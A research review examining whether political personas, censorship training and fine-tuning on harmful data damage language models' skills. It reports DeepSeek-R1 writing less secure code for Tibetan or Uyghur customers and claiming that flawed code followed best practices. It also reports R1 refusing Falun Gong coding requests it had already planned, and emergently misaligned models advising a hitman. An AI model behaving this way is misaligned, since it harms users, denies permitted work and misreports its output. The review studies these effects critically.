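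The design comes from research on people. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave each of 1,111 American adults one of four such tables, and 59% got the answer wrong. Among roughly the top tenth in numerical skill, 75% read the cream table correctly, but only 57% did so with the gun table. Numerical skill helped people with the gun table mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most skilled were also the most polarised.

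Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, report that several studies have reproduced the lower accuracy on political tables, but that most attempts to reproduce the greater bias among numerate people have failed. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, got the same mixed result when they tested 746 Western Europeans on immigration policy.

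Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias. Explaining the calculation helped only slightly, while printing the percentages in the table helped a great deal. Printing them would also be a useful check on a language model, because if it still misreads the gun table, the cause is something other than division.

### Giving a model a political identity in the prompt

In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning* (2025), Dash and colleagues used prompts to assign identities to language models. Models with a political identity read evidence on gun control more accurately when the right answer suited that identity.

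The experiment put the political identity in the prompt and left the weights unchanged, so the errors can't be capability loss, and removing the identity restores the model's ordinary behaviour. The experiment shows that a political identity is enough to make a model misread numbers it could otherwise read correctly. It doesn't show that partisan fine-tuning has the same effect, or how large the effect would be. Fine-tuning could have a stronger effect, since Graham and colleagues found that it generally shifted GPT-4.1's politics further than examples in the prompt did. It could also damage the underlying skill, which a prompt can't do.

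Prompts alone can have large effects on test scores. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), researchers asked models to answer reasoning questions as various kinds of people. Scores were 33% lower on average when the persona was physically disabled than when it was able-bodied. ChatGPT-3.5 answered some questions correctly as the able-bodied persona but incorrectly as the disabled one. Someone who saw only the lower scores could easily mistake the drop for a loss of ability.

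A political subject may not be enough to cause the bias without an assigned identity. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political studies with ten models, without assigning personas. The prompts included the cues that had swayed people in the original studies, such as being told that they would have to justify their party affiliation. No model's responses correlated strongly with the human participants' responses. These studies asked for opinions and ratings of arguments, so they don't contradict the result on gun-control data, but they make it risky to assume that a model will be biased in the same situations as a person.

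Giving a model a political identity in the prompt can also reproduce the pattern that Feng and colleagues found after training. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had six models take on politically extreme personas and classify harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed, but personas with different politics differed in how readily they labelled content as harmful. On a task about political targets, they tended to defend their own side and play down harmfulness on the other. A more capable model isn't necessarily more neutral, since in larger models personas agreed more with others that shared their ideology and less with the rest.

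The effect isn't always large. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and found that political personas affected hate-speech detection less than model size or the targeted group did. Some personas also didn't change the models' views as intended. For example, asking for an authoritarian left-winger didn't make most models' social views more authoritarian. A finding that a persona has no effect on accuracy therefore means little unless the researchers also check that the model's politics changed.

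Longer reasoning might remove some of these errors, because a model that writes out both percentages is less likely to take a shortcut. Evidence from nonpolitical tasks is encouraging but mixed. *DERELAB* (2026) measured how much worse models handle evidence against their current conclusion. On one type of problem, Qwen3-32B had a gap of 0.670 in its ordinary mode and 0.008 with extended thinking, so it could weigh the evidence properly but didn't by default.

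*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested whether models can judge an argument's logic when it conflicts with intuition. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 100% when logic and intuition agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. Qwen3-Next 80B fell from 86.3% to 58.3%, even though the version tested was built to reason before answering.

None of these studies tested the same model on the four tables before and after political fine-tuning. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced economics models would suit such a test. If the partisan models still read the cream tables correctly but misread the gun tables in opposite directions, their political slant would be interfering with a skill they still have. If all three models got worse at both kinds of table, fine-tuning itself would be the more likely cause.

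## DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when Tibet or the Uyghurs were mentioned

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a study by the US security firm CrowdStrike, reports that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs (a mostly Muslim people in north-western China) or Falun Gong (a spiritual movement that China bans). R1 is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 with downloadable weights, and it often refuses to discuss subjects that China censors. These subjects can also appear in requests for programs with no political content, for example when a prompt for card-payment software mentions a politically sensitive customer.

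This would be a context-dependent loss, which ordinary coding benchmarks miss. The refusals are well documented, but the evidence for less secure code is weaker than the headline figures suggest. No experiment has shown that political training caused the less secure code.

### How the test worked

CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks in ten security categories, including databases, web development and cryptography. It put the political content in the system prompt, an instruction that the model receives before the user's message. The system prompt always began "You are a helpful assistant that generates code" and usually went on to describe the customer, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The coding task stayed the same.

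CrowdStrike used 121 versions of the system prompt. Thirteen named a specific organisation, usually a large US company. The other 108 appear to be every combination of 12 settings (such as a healthcare provider, an industrial control system or no setting) and nine geopolitical phrases (such as "based in Tibet", "run by the Islamic State" or no phrase). CrowdStrike sent each task five times with each version, giving 250 responses per version and 30,250 per model. It ran the full R1 model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app can't explain the results.

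Another language model acted as judge, grading the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator also graded 85 randomly chosen answers, and the judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, which means about eight mistakes. Random mistakes would tend to shrink a real difference between prompts, so they are unlikely to have created one. It is more concerning that the judge might grade an answer differently if it contains the word "Tibet". CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge was equally accurate with and without the political phrases.

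### Insecure code and refusals

R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%. The difference is 8.2 percentage points, or 43% of the baseline.

In one example, CrowdStrike asked for code to handle PayPal payments. R1 wrote a secure version when the prompt didn't mention a customer. When the prompt said the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, handled user data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. It still wrote that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

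In a follow-up experiment, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web application for a Uyghur group, using a longer prompt that contained several of the sensitive terms. R1 built a working site with a sign-up form, a user database and an administrator's panel. But it never added authentication, so anyone could open the panel and read the users' data. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe vulnerabilities every time. In 35% of the attempts, R1 hashed passwords insecurely or not at all.

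For comparison, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a football fan-club website. Those sites also had flaws, but much less severe ones. This is suggestive, but CrowdStrike doesn't say how many sites it generated or how often the fan-club versions failed. It also designed the Uyghur prompt to provoke bad behaviour, so the result doesn't show how R1 would respond to a typical Uyghur customer.

R1 refused 45% of coding requests for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. R1's chains of thought show that it was often able to do the task, so these refusals are a change of disposition rather than a loss of ability. The reasoning sometimes described Falun Gong as sensitive, turned to the technical question and set out a detailed plan, frequently with system requirements and code snippets, before R1 gave a one-line apology as its final answer. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch"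 because it happened without any external filter.

### The 42% figure is for the Islamic State

CrowdStrike's results first appeared in the *Washington Post* in September 2025, with different figures. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, 22.8% of answers had flaws when the request was for an industrial control system, and 42.1% did when the Islamic State would be running the system. Code for Tibet, Taiwan or Falun Gong was only "somewhat more apt" to be of low quality.

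Some coverage blurred this distinction. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports nearly twice as many flaws in code for the Islamic State, Falun Gong, Tibet and Taiwan as a group, but the article gives the 42.1% figure only for the Islamic State. It also reports that code for American customers was the most secure.

The two accounts use different baselines. The September figure of 22.8% is for prompts that mention industrial control systems but no group, whereas the November figure of 19% is for prompts with no description. The November report also lists the Islamic State among its phrases but gives no vulnerability rate for it.

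The increase from 19% to 27.2% came with two additions to the prompt, an industrial control system and Tibet. If the September and November figures come from the same data, the industrial control system accounts for 3.8 points of the increase and Tibet for the other 4.4. They probably do, since 22.8% and 27.2% are exactly 57 and 68 out of 250, the number of responses for each version of the prompt.

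### How strong the evidence is

Assuming that the 19% baseline also comes from 250 responses, the standard error of the difference between it and the Tibet figure is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

or 3.8 percentage points. The 8.2-point gap is therefore about 2.2 standard errors. In a study with only two prompts, chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time.

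But CrowdStrike had 120 other prompts to compare with the baseline. Even if no description had any effect, one or two would probably look at least this much worse by chance. A strict correction for 120 comparisons would require a gap of about 3.5 standard errors. The Tibet result also seems to be among the largest for groups that China disfavours, since CrowdStrike summarises those increases as "up to 50%". It is only 4.4 points, or 1.1 standard errors, above the 22.8% for industrial control systems in general.

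Five answers to the same task are likely to resemble each other, so 250 responses contain less information than answers to 250 different tasks would. But both prompts used the same 50 tasks, which removes some of the noise from differences in difficulty. Working out the net effect on the calculation would require the results for each task.

CrowdStrike states that several phrases, including mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet, had statistically significant effects. This could well be true even though the Tibet example is weak. "Based in Tibet" appears in 12 versions of the prompt, which should give 3,000 responses to compare with 3,000 that had the same settings and no geopolitical phrase. The standard error would then be about 1 point before allowing for repeated tasks, so an average increase of 3 or 4 points would be hard to dismiss as chance. But CrowdStrike doesn't publish these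 averages, name its statistical test or say whether it corrected for multiple comparisons.

The Islamic State result is stronger. R1 refused 61% of requests for that group, which would leave about 98 answers out of 250. A rise from 22.8% to 42.1% would then be about 3.4 standard errors. However, the tasks R1 agreed to do may not be typical. If it refused simple tasks more often than complicated ones, the remaining code would have more flaws even if mentioning the group didn't affect how R1 wrote it.

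### Attempts to repeat the result

Two researchers in MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, tried to reproduce the effect on R1 and failed. gersonkroiz describes four approaches in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. The first copied CrowdStrike's method with 20 tasks, two of its prominent trigger phrases and a control, with five responses to each task. The second kept this set-up but asked the judge yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. Neither produced a noticeable difference.

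The third approach tested whether R1 could still solve programming problems, including some from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest questions. R1 solved them normally even when the prompts were much more hostile to the Chinese government. In one set of tasks, it began refusing only when the prompt linked the customer to a "Falun Gong terrorist group". The fourth approach used 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark that checks code with an analysis program instead of a language-model judge. Again, the researchers saw no noticeable difference.

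These failed replications are weaker evidence against CrowdStrike's claim than they may seem. With 100 responses per prompt, an experiment would detect a true increase from 19% to 27.2% less than a third of the time. With 282 samples, it would detect the increase about two-thirds of the time, if the rates on that benchmark were similar. The researchers also had no security background and lacked many details of the original method.

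The first experiment also had a much higher baseline than CrowdStrike's. Its judge rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without a political phrase, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's test. A commenter who read the answers thought the judge was right. Either way, when nearly all the code already fails, the test has little room to show that a phrase makes it worse. The difference also shows how much a vulnerability rate depends on the tasks and on what counts as vulnerable.

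The closest follow-up on newer models is Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026). The US government contractor tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a system prompt almost identical to CrowdStrike's. The 27 versions of the prompt included a bank in Tibet, a Uyghur human rights group, a Falun Gong organisation and a football fan club. Booz Allen gives vulnerability figures only for a US federal agency, so the report isn't a good replication, though the tests were broad enough for one. It says, without figures, that on topics such as Taiwanese independence the models either refused strongly or wrote noticeably more vulnerable code.

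With the federal agency prompt, Qwen3-Coder's vulnerability score rose by 130%. The scores for DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiniMax M2.5 rose by 20% or less, Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. In the earlier study, by contrast, R1 wrote its most secure code for American customers. Both results could be right, since the models are different, but together they don't support the general claim that Chinese models write worse code for anyone Beijing dislikes.

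Booz Allen reports no margins of error, and because of refusals it scored only 1,016 of its 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it sells services to the US government and promotes its ability to evaluate foreign models. Booz Allen recommends banning Chinese models from government work but acknowledges it has no proof the flaws are intentional.

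### What might cause the effect

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. It suggests that the behavior may come from training R1 to comply with a Chinese regulation that requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". This training may have taught R1 to associate words like "Uyghurs" with bad qualities, and those associations may then have led it to behave badly in general, as in emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike couldn't test this hypothesis because it didn't have a copy of R1 without the political training.

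The Islamic State result fits this explanation less well, because Western models also refuse to help the group and text from all over the world associates it with violence. R1 could have learned that association in pretraining, without any training in Chinese political values. The same might apply to Falun Gong, because Chinese text about it is likely to be hostile. Another possible explanation, reported in the *Washington Post*, is that R1's training data contains worse code from places like Tibet than from the United States.

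CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-distill-llama-70B, and found much the same biases, often more extreme. DeepSeek made this model by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. Since DeepSeek didn't pretrain Llama, the pretraining data it chose for R1 can't have affected the smaller model directly. Llama either picked up the bias from R1's answers or already had it. Testing the original Llama would distinguish between these possibilities. CrowdStrike tested an unnamed 70-billion-parameter Western model, but published its vulnerability rate only for prompts without trigger words.

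Some evidence suggests that R1's later training made it more likely to refuse. *R1dacted* (2025) took 10,030 prompts that R1 censored and gave them to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training. V3 censored far fewer of them. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the models because it includes only prompts that R1 censored. The study also measured censorship rather than code security, so it doesn't show whether V3 writes more secure code than R1 when a prompt mentions Tibet.

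R1 might also write worse code because it is partly inclined to refuse. A model that uses its reasoning to decide whether to help could check the program less, or stop at a minimal answer. Booz Allen describes a case in which MiniMax M2.5 reasoned about whether its rules allowed it to write missile-defence software, then eventually wrote code that imported six software packages that didn't exist. One example can't establish the cause. Comparing the length and content of R1's reasoning with and without the political phrases would be an easy test, but CrowdStrike reports no such comparison.

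Finally, the effect may not depend on politics, because any odd detail in a prompt can affect a model's answer. CrowdStrike assumes that an unbiased model's code wouldn't change at all when the prompt mentions an irrelevant customer, which is probably too strict. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) added the user's nationality, gender and experience to prompts for purely technical tasks that didn't require this information. Across 18 descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's correctness fell by an average of 1.54 percentage points, while GPT-OSS-120B's rose by 3.4% to 5.7%.

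However, Gupta and colleagues found no systematic effect on security, which suggests that irrelevant details alone don't explain CrowdStrike's results. But their descriptions covered ordinary users, and they didn't test R1. A better control would be to ask R1 to write code for a bank in Bhutan or a little-known religious group that China doesn't censor. If those prompts reduced the code's security as much as the ones about Tibet and Falun Gong, unfamiliarity would be a better explanation than political training.

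### Training R1 to answer censored questions

Another approach is to train R1 to discuss the censored subjects and see whether its code for Tibet improves. The AI search company Perplexity released a suitable model, R1 1776, in 2025, and Microsoft has also made one. Nobody appears to have published results from CrowdStrike's test on either model. If the code did not improve, the result would be hard to interpret, because a model might learn to discuss Tibet openly and still write worse code for Tibetan customers. If the gap in code security disappeared, that would be evidence for CrowdStrike's explanation, particularly if the gap remained in a control model trained on unrelated questions.

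*DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Perplexity trained R1 1776. Human experts identified about 300 topics that China censors, and Perplexity used a classifier to find 40,000 prompts about them. It then fine-tuned R1 on factual answers, each with a chain of thought in R1's usual style. On a test of 1,000 sensitive prompts, the original R1 censored about 85% and R1 1776 censored none. Existing tests of R1 1776 also show what happened to its ordinary skills.

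Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the model's mathematics and reasoning as on par with the original DeepSeek-R1. According to the article, scores on MMLU, MATH-500 and DROP, a reading test that involves some arithmetic, changed by a few tenths of a percent. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, a difference of about a third of one question.

Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports a less favourable comparison. Microsoft trained its own version of R1 on about 350,000 multilingual examples about topics with reported biases and 110,000 safety examples. It then tested all three models:

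| Test | Original R1 | R1 1776 | Microsoft's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.3% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| Word problems in English | 97.2% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Word problems in Chinese | 88.0% | 79.6% | 90.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| HumanEval | 86.6% | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 89.7% | 87.4% | 91.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.1% | 48.4% | 63.2% |

R1 1776 lost 8.4 percentage points on Chinese word problems, about 2.6 standard errors on a 250-question test. Microsoft calls this a significant regression. Perplexity's published benchmarks wouldn't have revealed it, since none of them tested mathematics in Chinese. Microsoft doesn't explain the loss. R1 1776 might have become worse at the calculations in Chinese, or started giving answers in a form the scoring program didn't recognise.

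R1 1776 also scored lower on every coding test, but the individual differences are small. On HumanEval, for example, it solved only four fewer problems. Microsoft was comparing its own product with a competitor's, and it doesn't report repeated training runs. Removing political censorship doesn't inevitably cause these losses, because Microsoft's own model became just as willing to discuss the banned topics and did about as well as the original R1 or better on every test in the table.

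Microsoft's 10-point gain on LiveCodeBench should also be read cautiously, because political and safety examples are unlikely to have taught R1 much about programming. The test cut answers off at 8,000 tokens, so a model could improve its score just by finishing its reasoning sooner. R1 1776 may have scored lower because it took longer to finish its reasoning, in which case it might recover the lost points if the limit were raised.

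## Training on toxic comments and harmful advice, tested on code and mathematics

CrowdStrike suggests that emergent misalignment may explain R1's insecure code. In the best-known case, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

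In that case, a bad technical habit spread to the model's apparent values. The reverse question is whether training on hostile or harmful text makes a model worse at technical work. In the experiments so far, most models scored about as well as before on arithmetic and science questions, but their code may have become more flawed, and some models' free-form answers became much less coherent.

### Insecure code in, harmful answers out

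Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with a program that had a security hole, without comment or warning. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to a small set of open-ended questions 20% of the time, up from 0% before training. It suggested that a user fed up with their husband hire a hitman, and that a bored user take expired medicines. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about half the time after the same kind of training.

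Betley and colleagues trained one control model on secure code and another on the same insecure code, but with requests that openly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The second result suggests that learning to write flawed code isn't enough to change a model's values. Betley and colleagues hypothesize that the apparent intention behind the code matters, and later work has linked the broad misalignment to a "toxic persona" feature inside the model.

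None of this measures whether the models became less competent. The article's main text reports no scores for mathematics, general programming or knowledge. The closest evidence is a series of tests on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba, after every ten steps of training. The model kept getting better at writing insecure code, which was the task it was being trained on. A program with a security hole may still do everything else the user wanted, so these tests don't measure whether the model could still code well.

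### Toxic comments and the security of code

In *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI-written code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how fine-tuning on toxic text affects technical performance. They took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 benign comments, about 144,000 tokens per set, from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. They fine-tuned versions of two models, each on one set or the other: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which specialises in code. The paper's text mentions 17 variants, but its results list 16 fine-tuned models and the two originals.

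Each model took the HumanEval programming test five times. Two programs then scanned the solutions. Bandit looks for known security risks in Python, and Pylint checks more generally for errors and questionable coding habits. Wu and colleagues add the percentages from the two programs and call the total the vulnerability rate.

They report that vulnerabilities rose by 16% in relative terms after training on benign comments and by 34% after training on toxic ones. In absolute terms, these are the rates for the six settings in which they trained one model on each set:

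| Model and training | Original | Benign comments | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 pass over the data | 14.4% | 14.9% | 18.4% |
| Llama, 8 passes | 14.4% | 15.5% | 20.3% |
| Qwen, 1 pass | 10.0% | 11.2% | 12.4% |
| Qwen, 1 pass, doubled learning rate | 10.0% | 17.8% | 19.3% |
| Qwen, 2 passes | 10.0% | 11.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen, 8 passes | 10.0% | 10.0% | 12.4% |

Averaged over the six settings, the rate was 11.5% for the original models, 13.6% after training on benign comments and 16.1% after training on toxic ones. Training on benign comments raised the rate by 2.1 points, nearly half of the 4.6-point increase with toxic comments, so toxicity can explain only the remaining 2.5 points.

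The 34% figure is also hard to reproduce. Averaging each model's variants and then averaging the two models gives the reported 16% for benign comments but about 40% for toxic ones.

Models trained on toxic comments scored lower than those trained on benign ones in all six pairs, and a combined significance test gives p = 0.004. But the test appears to compare five HumanEval runs from one trained model with five from another, so it doesn't account for variation between training runs. The Qwen results suggest that training details matter a lot, since doubling the learning rate raised the benign model's HumanEval score from 11.2% to 17.8%, a bigger change than toxicity caused in any pair.

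The Qwen results don't really support Wu and colleagues' further conclusion that longer training makes the damage worse. With other settings unchanged, the toxic models' rates after one, two, four and eight passes were 12.4%, 13.4%, 12.7% and 12.4%. The gap between the toxic and benign models was widest at eight passes only because the benign model had returned to the original rate. A Qwen model trained for sixteen passes over the toxic comments did reach 17.6%, but its learning rate was also five times as high and its LoRA matrices were larger.

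### What the scanners counted

Across the six pairs, models trained on toxic data scored 2.5 points higher on average than those trained on benign data, with Pylint contributing 2.2 points and Bandit 0.3. For Llama, Bandit found slightly fewer problems after one pass over toxic comments than over benign ones (0.95% against 1.20%), and almost the same number after eight passes (2.74% against 2.68%).

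Relying on Pylint considerably weakens the claim about security. Wu and colleagues counted only its errors and warnings, and they switched off several warnings unrelated to security, but Pylint wasn't designed to find vulnerabilities. It flags problems like undefined names and unused variables, which are signs of careless code that an attacker usually can't exploit. A fairer summary of the Llama results is that training on toxic comments made the model's code messier.

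HumanEval is also poorly suited to detecting security flaws, because most of its problems require a short, self-contained function that doesn't handle passwords, databases or untrusted files. The same comparison on tasks like CrowdStrike's, such as processing payments, would be more informative.

Wu and colleagues write that the code's functional correctness stayed the same or improved after fine-tuning. For Llama this is only roughly true, though there is no sign that it lost the ability to program. The original solved 48.5% of the problems on the first attempt. Three of its five fine-tuned versions did worse, with a low of 41.6% after one pass over toxic comments. The other two, which had trained on toxic comments for longer, solved 53.4% and 51.3%. With ten attempts per problem, the original solved 80.5% and the fine-tuned versions solved between 77.3% and 83.3%.

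Qwen's figures are harder to trust. The original model solved only 15.9% of the problems, a third of Llama's score, although Qwen is four times Llama's size and specialises in code. Ten attempts raised this only to 19.5%. One possible cause is that Qwen presented its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read. Fine-tuning raised its score to as much as 23.5%, but this might only mean that more of its answers were readable. Until someone explains the low baseline, Qwen's scores are weak evidence of whether the comments helped or harmed its programming.

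Putting bad material in a prompt may have less effect than training on it, as Graham and colleagues generally found with political examples. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues showed six larger models either a vulnerable function or a repaired version of it, then asked for a different function in the same style. The new code had the vulnerability 48.7% of the time after the vulnerable example and 45.4% after the repaired one. The difference was not statistically significant for any single model, and they conclude that models don't learn vulnerabilities this way. But the rate was higher after the vulnerable example in all six models, by 1.0 to 5.5 points, so a small effect is quite possible.

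### Eight models and thirteen harmful datasets

Domingues and colleagues provide much broader evidence with EMERGE, their benchmark for emergent misalignment. They used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on thirteen datasets, one at a time. Most of the datasets contain bad advice or wrong answers on subjects such as law, medicine and car repair. One contains Betley and colleagues' insecure code, and another has about 13,000 misaligned answers on political opinions. When a dataset came in several strengths, they chose the most blatant version.

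They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour, they compared the share of coherent answers that showed it before and after training:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer is now bad. If a model deceived people in 20% of its answers before training and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

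Skill is the average change on GSM8K, IFEval and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Coherence is the share of free-form answers that make reasonable sense to two judge models, whether or not the answers are harmful. The table gives each model's average over the thirteen datasets:

| Model | Misalignment shift | Skill | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 pp | −23.0 pp |
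| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 pp | −11.1 pp |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 pp | −26.5 pp |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 pp | −14.2 pp |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 pp | −16.7 pp |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 pp | −12.9 pp |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 pp | −0.9 pp |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 pp | −0.1 pp |

Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B all behaved much worse after training, but their skill scores changed by less than 2 points. A model can therefore pick up bad values from its training data and still be about as good as before at arithmetic, science questions and following instructions.

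Qwen3.8-27B also kept its skill, but the training barely changed its behaviour, so this is almost no evidence that such training leaves skill intact. The researchers suggest that the model's unusual design may explain why it changed so little. Only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each token to the others. The other 48 use a different mechanism for this, which the LoRA set-up did not modify.

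Models trained on bad answers lost 1.36 points of skill on average, while the controls, trained on good answers to matched questions, gained 0.14. The content of the bad answers therefore seems to have lowered skill by only about 1.5 points. All of the net loss came from Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, since the other six models gained 0.3 points on average.

The results don't explain why Gemma-3-4B and Ministral lost the most skill. Gemma-3-4B is the smallest of the eight models, but Qwen3-8B is also small and largely kept its scores. Ministral may be unusually sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. Training it on secure code, which should be harmless, produced a misalignment shift of 0.275, while no other control model exceeded 0.090. This sensitivity may also account for some of its lost skill.

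Coherence, the share of free-form answers that made sense, fell much further than skill in most models. Qwen3-8B's coherence fell by 26.5 points while its skill score rose by 1 point. Short tests with definite answers therefore miss some kinds of damage. Domingues and colleagues regard the loss of coherence as a side effect of fine-tuning, since it doesn't track misalignment closely. But these scores are averages over only the harmful datasets, so they don't show how much coherence the controls lost.

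### Scores for each kind of training data

The averages hide large differences between datasets. These are the changes on each test in percentage points, averaged over the eight models. An asterisk means that the training data included the subject of the test, and the researchers leave those results out of their skill averages:

| Training data | Science questions | Arithmetic | Following instructions |
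|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mathematics | −0.3 | −22.6* | +0.7 |
| "Evil" replies | −4.1* | −6.1 | +0.4 |
| Bad legal advice | −10.6 | −5.6 | −0.3 |
| Bad financial advice | −4.1 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Wrong science | −1.9* | −3.7 | −3.6 |
| Bad advice on cars | −0.2 | −3.6 | +1.8 |
| Bad career advice | −0.5 | −3.1 | +0.4 |
| Bad advice on education | −0.4 | −2.8 | −0.9 |
| Insecure code | −0.4 | −2.6 | −0.6 |
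| Political opinions | −0.2 | +1.1 | −1.0 |
| Bad medical advice | −4.4 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Made-up facts | −0.2* | +1.5* | +0.8 |
| Flattery | −0.3* | +1.9 | +1.8 |

The political dataset had no clear effect on any of the three tests. This agrees with Graham and colleagues' result for GPT-4.1 and extends it to other models, other tests and a much larger set of political examples.

Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that made GPT-4o misaligned, lowered these models' scores by 2.6 points on arithmetic and by less than a point on the other tests. These figures partly fill the gap in Betley and colleagues' results, although GPT-4o wasn't one of the eight models tested.

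Training on bad medical advice slightly improved arithmetic, whereas the model that Graham and colleagues trained on false claims about food safety lost 16 points on the same arithmetic test. False claims alone therefore don't have to damage arithmetic. However, the training methods were very different. Graham and colleagues made four passes over 100 examples, while Domingues and colleagues made one pass over about 10,000.

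Training on bad legal advice produced the largest loss outside the subject of the training data, an average of 10.6 points on science questions across the eight models. These losses total about 85 points. A single model can't account for all of them, because falling from a perfect score to random guessing on four-option questions is a drop of only 75 points. At least two models must have become worse, but the average doesn't show which ones.

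The smaller losses deserve less attention. The arithmetic test used only 200 GSM8K problems, so one model's score has a standard error of 2 to 3 points. Eight unrelated datasets all lowered arithmetic scores, but this is weaker evidence of a general effect than eight independent tests would be, because all of them used the same 200 problems and the same eight models, two of which lost skill easily.

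The test also cut answers off at 320 tokens. If fine-tuning made a model's explanations longer, the model could hit this limit before reaching the answer and lose marks without getting worse at arithmetic. The science test doesn't have this problem because it compares the probabilities the model gives to the options and requires no written answer.

### Mistaking incompetence for misalignment

Suppose a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach, and a fine-tuned model recommends vinegar. The model may have learned to give harmful advice, or it may have lost some of its medical knowledge. More medical data might fix the second problem but not the first.

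The usual way of measuring emergent misalignment doesn't separate these cases. Betley and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge how harmful each answer was, and discarded incoherent answers. Under the judge's instructions, included in the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, "an answer that is completely incorrect could still score 100" for coherence. The filter therefore removes gibberish but keeps fluent mistakes. This probably doesn't matter much for their main questions, since a model is unlikely to recommend a hitman out of ignorance, but it matters more for questions of fact. Betley and colleagues also cite another team's experiment with incorrect answers written by people, where misalignment correlated strongly with incoherence.

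EMERGE has the same difficulty with four of its eight behaviours: hallucination, flattery, deception and discrimination. For these, the judges compare an answer with a reference, so a model that has forgotten a fact may seem to be making things up, and one that can no longer follow an argument may seem to be giving in to the user.

Incompetence can also hide misalignment. A badly damaged model might comply with a dangerous request but write instructions too vague to be useful, and the judges would rate the answer as fairly safe. Incoherent answers are excluded from the results, so for a model like Qwen3-8B, the misalignment score covers far fewer answers after training than before, and those answers may not be typical.

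A change in values or habits can be mistaken for lost skill. The EMERGE models scored 22.6 points lower on arithmetic after training on wrong mathematics. They may have forgotten how to calculate, or they may have learned that wrong answers were expected. Betley and colleagues found a clearer example when they fine-tuned a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had not been trained to chat. It answered every question with code, even questions about marriage and boredom, so it would have scored very badly on a knowledge test whatever it knew.

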